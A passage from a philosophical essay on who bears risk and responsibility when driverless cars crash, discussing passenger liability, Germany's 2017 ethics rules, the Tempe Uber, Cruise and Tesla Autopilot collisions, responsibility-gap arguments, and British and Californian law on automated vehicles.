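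A patient on the way to hospital raises a related difficulty. Kauppinen says that a driver is plausibly not liable at all if no one else can get a heart-attack victim to hospital in time, because it would be unreasonable to expect the driver to stay at home. McMahan doubts that we can draw such a line. If an ambulance driver's purpose protects her from liability, he asks, what about someone taking a child to the doctor, a sick dog to the vet, or a paper to a philosophy colloquium? Kauppinen can answer that liability comes in degrees, but a car can't measure those degrees if its only information is the destination, because it can't distinguish a passenger having a stroke from one visiting the hospital gift shop.

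Even if the patient isn't liable, that doesn't change the conclusion about the hospital cases. The car in those cases has working brakes, while Jerry's is out of control and will probably kill somebody whichever way it goes.

A robotaxi passenger also has less to do with the car than Jerry does. A bus passenger knows that buses occasionally kill people, boards voluntarily and could perhaps have walked. Still, it would be strange to call her responsible when the bus skids, because it would have made the journey without her. The robotaxi passenger did bring the car to that street by summoning it, but she has no more control over its brakes or software than a bus passenger has over those of a bus. Kauppinen counts users among the supervisors who, on Nyholm's view, share responsibility for what a machine does. That fits Jerry reasonably well, but a robotaxi's supervisors are its operators, who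 are not in the car and so cannot be made to suffer the crash, however it steers. Kauppinen's rule may therefore pick the passenger mainly because she is the only person with any responsibility whom the car could make bear the harm.

She also may not have increased the risk to anyone. Suppose that a robotaxi is a tenth as likely as a careful driver to hit a pedestrian, and that she leaves her own car at home to take one. Kauppinen can reply that she might have walked. But his argument depends on the remaining risk being more than negligible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the driver and the man with the rigged phone seem to differ only in degree, because each runs a very small risk of killing someone. As the cars become safer, the risk of riding in one gets closer to the risk of making a phone call, and at some point the first step of Kauppinen's argument would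 no longer be true.

Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters, but suspects that it may matter only indirectly. Perhaps we count the user as doing harm when the car does harm partly because we see her as responsible for the risk. Her doing harm, and not the risk alone, would then count against saving her at the pedestrian's expense. Suppose that in some country the operators alone were held responsible for robotaxis, and everybody regarded a robotaxi passenger as they regard someone on a bus. On Woollard's suggestion, the passenger might no longer count as doing what the car does, and the case for directing the risk towards her would be weaker. On Kauppinen's view, nothing would have changed, because the passenger made the same choice knowing the same facts. Woollard's suggestion seems more plausible for robotaxis, because bus and robotaxi passengers make such similar choices.

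### The German rule

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) refused to let cars offset one life against another, but it did adopt a principle about who should bear the risk. Under its ninth rule, people involved in generating mobility risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". The law firm Bird & Bird described the guidelines as non-binding, but the rule shows that something like Kauppinen's idea had support outside philosophy.

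The rule treats involvement as all or nothing, while Kauppinen sees degrees. Presumably Jerry is involved and Sven, on the footpath, is not, but the rule leaves unclear whether a cyclist, a sleeping passenger or a child on the way to a swimming lesson is involved. The German rule also forbids any distinction by age. This seems to prohibit treating a six-year-old passenger differently from an adult, which a programmer who follows Kauppinen would want the car to do because the child didn't choose to be there.

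The commission also said that no one may impose on a car's user a duty of solidarity that includes giving up his life, and that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. This is hard to reconcile with the ninth rule in Jerry's case, where the car will kill either Jerry or Janey, who was not involved. One solution is to read "sacrifice" narrowly. On that reading, a car that steers at Janey to avoid the ravine sacrifices her, but a car that was already heading for her and merely fails to turn might not. Kauppinen suggests a similar distinction for human drivers, but he rejects any setting that lets users ensure their own survival. He thinks users can reasonably be asked to accept a minute chance of dying so that the car never spares them by killing someone else.

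The commission allowed general programming to reduce injuries because it could lower everyone's risk equally, and compared this with compulsory vaccination. Kauppinen's rule cannot be justified that way, because it lowers the risk to pedestrians and raises it for passengers. It has to rest on a claim that passengers owe it to pedestrians to accept the added risk.

### Stopping the car by force

So far, the programmer has decided who bears the risk. Now suppose that Janey has an explosive, like the pedestrian in McMahan's example, and that a park attendant can raise a row of steel bollards in the car's path.

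If the car is empty, Janey may blow it up. She doesn't need to show that it has forfeited a right, because a present-day car has no rights of its own. Only the owner has a claim against her, and Woollard's view that people have much weaker protection for their property than for their bodies suggests that this claim is easily outweighed. Janey could presumably destroy the car to avoid a broken leg, but not to save her picnic. The attendant may raise the bollards for the same reason, and he should do so if it puts nobody in danger.

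With Jerry inside, what each person may do depends on whether he is liable. If McMahan's account covers passengers, Janey may blow up the car, the attendant may help her, and Jerry may not shoot her first, since nobody may defend himself against a harm to which he is liable. If Jerry isn't liable, Janey needs another justification, and Quong offers one. He thinks a person may kill someone who poses a mortal threat to her, even someone who has kept all his rights, because she would otherwise be morally required to give up her life. But this permission rests on what Janey stands to lose, so it doesn't obviously extend to the attendant.

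The permission to kill an innocent threat may not even cover Janey. The falling fat man will himself crush the person below, whereas Jerry is only inside the car that will crush Janey, and it would hit her just as hard if his seat were empty. Thomson allows the person below to kill the fat man, but she does not allow people to kill someone who innocently blocks their escape from danger. A passenger who isn't liable looks more like that obstructor, or like a stranger tied to a rolling boulder. So if choosing to ride doesn't make passengers liable, they have a stronger claim not to be killed than the falling man does.

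The child has the strongest claim not to be killed. McMahan (2018) holds that a person who threatens someone without being responsible for it has not forfeited the right not to be killed, and that killing her is not normally justified as the lesser evil either. A child who merely sits in the car should have at least as much protection. Janey would then have to let the car hit her rather than blow it up. That is a lot to ask, and many people would excuse her for blowing it up.

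The bollards make the problem easier. If hitting them carries a 5% risk of killing the child but would save Janey from almost certain death, the attendant can justify raising them as the lesser evil without claiming that the child has lost any right.

The car, its owner and the danger to Janey are the same in all of these cases, but what she may do to the car depends on who is inside it and how they came to be there. Principles about passengers matter more here than anywhere else, because they determine how much force people may use. But they don't explain why anyone may use force at all. Janey may stop the empty car because it is about to kill her, and she would have that reason even if no car had ever carried a passenger.

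## Collisions in Tempe and San Francisco: who answers for the machine

After a crash, people ask who must answer for the harm. If a car is somebody's tool, that person should normally have to answer for what it does. So if a passenger hardly ever has to answer for the car, it is probably not her tool in the sense the passenger thesis requires.

### What the car detected in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed her. The investigators' *Preliminary Report* records that the car had no passengers. The only person inside was Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

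The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's own data to reconstruct the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | What the system took Herzberg to be | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
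| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but she was partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the system changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

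The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Fearing that false alarms would make the car brake violently, Uber had programmed a one-second pause in which the system would check the hazard or the operator would take over. Nothing alerted Vasquez when the pause began. When it ended, avoiding Herzberg would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard to soften a collision. With a fifth of a second left, the system sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

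The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because both companies thought the two systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing with its braking active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But the NTSB concluded that Uber had made testing more dangerous by switching off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it.

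Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console from six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. She had looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data show no interaction at the time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on one phone while the show played on another. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact.

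The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's distraction. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. The NTSB leaves blame to prosecutors and courts. Polk (2019), a county attorney who reviewed the case because the local office had previously worked with Uber, found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

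### Twenty feet in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a person driving a Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Nissan's driver fled. Press reports at the time said nobody was in the robotaxi, which also hit the woman. According to Cruise, the car then classified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. She survived with serious injuries.

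Carrier Management (2024) reports on an analysis that General Motors commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged its own position. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop. Even a careful human driver might have been unable to avoid the first impact, but would be very unlikely to have driven on with a woman under the car.

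Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to install software that would keep them stationary after a similar crash (Fortune, 2023). By then California had suspended its driverless permits, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash. The federal road safety regulator fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024). It agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecution was deferred for three years (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise also settled with California's utilities commission for $112,500.

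All these payments concern what people at Cruise told or failed to tell officials, and none is a punishment for dragging the woman. Responsibility is much easier to assign for a false report than for a car that misjudges where it is, because people write reports. The report on Cruise's dealings with officials also calls for some caution, because the law firm that wrote it, Quinn Emanuel, has both Cruise and General Motors as clients (Smith, 2024).

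### A jury divides the fault

A third collision involved a less capable machine. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was badly injured.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33% at fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla said it would appeal.

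Autopilot is a driver assistance system that can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must supervise it throughout, and McGee also had his foot on the accelerator. The verdict therefore has little direct bearing on cars that drive themselves. It does show that a jury can find the supervisor mostly at fault and still hold the maker substantially responsible. The Tempe prosecutors never asked a jury to divide fault between the supervisor and the maker.

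Vasquez and McGee were both supposed to be supervising their cars, and the Cruise car was empty. Because none of these cars was carrying a mere passenger, it would be hard to settle who answers for any of them by asking what a passenger might do.

### Is there nobody to blame?

Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. We ordinarily blame people for what a machine does when they control it, but he argued that when a machine changes its own behaviour by learning, there may be nobody with enough control to be fairly blamed. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. The programmers cannot fully predict or control what the weapon will do, the commanding officer's orders do not determine it, and Sparrow thinks nobody can punish the weapon itself.

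Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, sets out the reasoning behind the gap, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible for a harm.
2. A person can be responsible only for harms that she could control or foresee.
3. The machine's own decisions take away people's control and foresight.
4. So nobody is responsible, although it seems that somebody should be.

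The crash in Tempe fits the third step badly. People at Uber chose the one-second pause and chose to have the car ignore where Herzberg had been; the car hadn't learned either behavior. They also chose to replace a crew of two with a single operator. Anyone designing a car for city streets can foresee that people sometimes cross in the wrong place. People were responsible for the death, though so many contributed to it that it is hard to divide the responsibility among them. If List is right that a company can itself be a moral agent, Uber may also have to answer for how those choices combined.

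The San Francisco collision comes a little closer to a responsibility gap, since three errors had to coincide and perhaps no engineer had imagined that combination. But somebody decided that a Cruise car should pull over after certain collisions, and it would have been reasonable to ask beforehand what would happen if the car misidentified the type of collision.

John Danaher worries about a "retribution gap". When a robot harms somebody, people will want someone punished, yet the robot is not fit to be punished and there may be no human who fully deserves it. The Tempe crash suggests a further danger, that people will punish whoever was closest to the machine. Vasquez did neglect what the prosecutor called her "one job". But the NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Her lawyer told the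 judge that with only one employee in the car, such a crash was bound to happen eventually. That doesn't excuse her, but it makes it odd that only she was convicted.

Vasquez's lapse also supports Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who argue that it would be unfair to expect the users of driverless cars to keep watch, because crashes will be too rare for anyone to stay alert for them. She had three weeks of training, was paid to watch, and had already completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. If she could not keep her eyes on the road, nobody should expect a tired passenger to do so. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would instead hold all users responsible together, as a community that creates the risk, and collect what they owe through a tax or compulsory insurance. This would compensate the victims, but Nyholm (2017) points out in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that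 it would probably not satisfy people who want someone punished.

### A child with a rake

Nyholm thinks the worry about responsibility gaps exaggerates how independent these machines are. Someone who switches on dangerous equipment that runs on a random process cannot predict or fully control what it will do, but he is plainly responsible if it hurts somebody. A gap would therefore require a machine that is both unpredictable and an agent acting on its own, outside human control.

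According to Nyholm, a driverless car is a more dependent kind of agent, because people supervise it and can stop it, take over from it or alter it. He compares it to a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents keep an eye on her is acting by herself. But if her father tells her to rake the leaves and watches to see that she does it properly, they are gardening together, even though she does most of the work. Nyholm thinks the car is more like the child raking leaves, because it doesn't choose where to go or how much safety matters.

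He then imagines an adult robbing a bank with a child, who carries the gun and again does most of the work. The adult is responsible because he began the robbery and is supervising it. Nyholm argues that a traveller who supervises her car and would take over if necessary is likewise responsible for what it does. If the company that makes the car monitors it and updates its software, the people there are mainly responsible.

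Vasquez seems to be such a supervisor, but her case also shows that an employer can give someone this role with little help in doing it. The alert came a fifth of a second before the impact, so the arrangement could work only if she never looked away. The father who watches his daughter rake can usually see trouble coming. An operator who must sit through hours of uneventful driving and then react within a second or two has a much harder task, and it seems fair to hold whoever designed the task partly responsible when she fails.

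The car in San Francisco had no supervisor on board, but Cruise could change the software of its whole fleet, as the recall showed. This is a kind of supervision, but it lets a company correct faults later, not control the car in the moment, and it came too late to help the woman under the car. Because a company with this ability has a reason to look for faults before they hurt anybody, it can be responsible for not having looked.

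Whether a robotaxi passenger is a supervisor depends on the answers to questions Nyholm lists for dividing up responsibility: who is supervising the car, who can start it, stop it or take over, whose preferences its driving follows, who is better placed to monitor it, and who understands roughly how it works. A passenger can start the journey and can perhaps ask the car to pull over. The answer to every other question is the company that runs the car. Nyholm says that a traveller may set the goal while the company determines the means, but he leaves open who is then most responsible.

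It seems fairly clear that a mere passenger isn't responsible for how a car drives. If I ask a taxi driver to take me to the station, I don't have to answer for it if he jumps a red light. I would share responsibility if I had promised him double the fare for getting there in five minutes. So would a passenger who chose an aggressive setting in a driverless car. Without such a setting, choosing the destination gives her no say in whether the car brakes.

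### Using an agent as an instrument

Köhler accepts that cars act under supervision but denies that they do anything together with us. When two people go for a walk together, rather than merely happening to walk side by side, each intends that they walk together. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of joint action requires each person to intend the joint activity, and to intend that it come about through both people's intentions and through plans that fit together. All this must be common knowledge between them. A car need not meet any of these conditions to do its job. It can aim to reach an address while the passenger aims to use it to get home.

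Köhler thinks that rival accounts of acting together would help Nyholm even less. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together take on obligations to each other, which a car cannot have. John Searle treats the intention to act together as a basic biological phenomenon. Nyholm has said elsewhere that he means collaboration within a hierarchy. Köhler replies that having one party give the orders affects how the parties' plans come to fit together, but they still need a shared activity.

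In Köhler's view, people use the car as an instrument, much as the police use dogs to find drugs and farmers use cats to keep down mice. We already have norms for using animals in this way. A breeder who sells a guard dog must train it properly, make sure the buyer can control it and warn him about the risks. The buyer must keep it away from innocent people and must not make it more dangerous. If either neglects these duties and the dog bites a child, we know whom to blame. Köhler expects the norms for artificial agents to be stricter, since people have more control over how a machine behaves than over how a dog does.

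This approach lets us judge the Tempe collision in more detail than the idea of collaboration does. A trainer should prepare a dog for the places where it will work, and Uber had not prepared its system for people crossing mid-block. A trainer should also provide some means of restraint, but Uber had switched off one set of brakes and relied on a lone operator. Vasquez, as the user, failed in her duty to keep control of the instrument. We can therefore hold both Uber and Vasquez responsible without deciding whether she and the car were driving together.

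Köhler answers the argument from unpredictability by distinguishing two kinds of case. In the first, nobody can predict what the machine will do. This is harmless in a chess program, but sending an armed robot that unpredictable into battle would be reckless, and whoever sent it would be responsible for what it did. In the second, the machine is reliable but could still go wrong, as a well-trained dog could. If the risk was small enough and everyone took due care, Köhler says, the harm is an accident. Nobody is responsible for it, but nobody should be, so there is no responsibility gap.

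That seems right about the man whom the car mistook for spilt sand. But the comparison with dogs makes accidents look more isolated than they are. Köhler says that if a dog and a machine each have a 5% risk of hurting a bystander, it makes no moral difference which we use. This is plausible for one of each. But a flaw in a dog's training usually affects only that dog, whereas all 950 of Cruise's cars needed the new software. A company that copies its software into a large fleet therefore has to take more care over each flaw than a breeder does, even when the risk from any one car is tiny.

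A passenger uses a robotaxi, but that alone doesn't make Köhler's view support the passenger thesis, because using something in the ordinary sense doesn't bring all the duties of a handler. If a dog sled carrying a tourist runs into a skier, we ask whether the driver had the dogs under control and who trained them. We don't ask the tourist to answer for the collision unless she did something to cause it, such as luring the dogs towards the skier. Köhler ties a user's responsibility to her control, what she can know about the risk and the duties of her role. A robotaxi passenger has very little control and can know very little about the risk. Her role does require her not to tamper with the sensors or open her door into a cyclist's path, and she is responsible if she does either, but this doesn't make her responsible for how the car drives.

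Someone who rides in her own driverless car has more to answer for. She may have to install updates, keep the cameras clean and repair the brakes. But she has these duties because she owns the car, so she would still have them if she sent it out empty to collect a parcel, and a friend riding with her would not share them.

### Paying without being to blame

Eggert thinks the debate about responsibility gaps conflates two things we might want after a crash, punishing somebody and compensating the victims. Only punishment requires a morally responsible person. A person may owe compensation because they caused the harm, benefited from it, or simply belong to a community. Victims can still have a claim after the wrongdoer has died and can no longer pay.

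Uber was never prosecuted, but it settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Cruise settled with the woman in San Francisco for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports. A company may settle only to avoid a trial, so these settlements don't prove what either company morally owed. But they were reached without first resolving the philosophical question of whose act each crash was.

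Eggert also considers whether users might accept responsibility in advance, somewhat like signing a waiver. Because they expect to benefit from a driverless car, there could be a reason for them to pay when it hurts someone, especially if it puts them first. The difficulty she sees is that we usually appeal to benefit when someone has gained from an injustice, and there may be nothing unjust about travelling in a car that makes the roads safer. The simplest way for robotaxi passengers to pay would be through their fares. They would then help to compensate victims without having supervised anything, just as a bus fare helps to pay for the bus company's insurance.

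Victims may be owed more than money. Eggert thinks there is value in putting wrongs right, and that, other things being equal, it is better if the wrongdoer does so. Handing decisions to machines may make this harder, which is some reason not to do it. But this reason can conflict with preventing harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and that in 70 of these cases somebody is to blame and can be made to answer for it. Robotaxis would kill 40, with somebody to blame in only five cases. Keeping the human drivers would give more families a wrongdoer to confront, but 60 more people would die each year.

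Eggert leaves the conflict unresolved in general, but says it would be fetishistic to prefer more harm just so that somebody could be made to put it right. We care about putting wrongs right because we care about the people who suffer them, and they would surely rather not be hit. She adds that the 40 would include some people who would have been safe among human drivers, not only people from the 100 whom drunk drivers would have killed. Their families could say that the city had lowered the total at their expense. That is a reason to compensate them generously and investigate the crash properly, but hardly a reason to return to drunk drivers.

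### The user-in-charge

The conflict is less severe if the law decides beforehand who will answer for the car. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this by giving people and companies defined roles. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. By that definition, neither Vasquez's car nor McGee's was driving itself, so Vasquez and McGee would both have been drivers, with a driver's duties.

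Before a car can legally drive itself, a company must register as its "authorised self-driving entity". This will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. The company must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally, and regulators can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation if it fails to do so. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, and a more serious offence if someone is killed or badly hurt as a result. These offences are meant to deter conduct like Cruise's false report to the American regulator.

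Some cars will still need a person who can take over. The Act calls her the "user-in-charge" if she is in the car and in a position to control it but is not controlling it. While the car drives itself, she is immune from prosecution for how it drives. She remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance, and must take over if the car signals her to. If she does not, she loses her immunity once the time allowed for the handover runs out. She therefore has to respond to the signal but does not have to watch the road, which is a fairer division of labour than the one in Tempe.

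Other journeys, such as those in a robotaxi, will have no user-in-charge. A licensed operator must then oversee the car, and everybody inside is only a passenger. Under the Act, a user-in-charge who is asleep thus has a duty to wake up and drive when the car signals them to take over, while a passenger asleep in an identical seat has no such duty.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to compensate the victim when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to find that person first, which is close to what Eggert's argument supports.

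Most of the 2024 Act, including the rules on authorisation and the immunity of the user-in-charge, is not yet in operation. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, and to allow pilots of taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

California has begun with a smaller problem, traffic violations. In September 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn, but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, under a state law known as AB 1777, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates the cars. Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice carries no automatic fine. California has nothing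 quite like Britain's user-in-charge, but the notice goes to the manufacturer even when a passenger is in the car.
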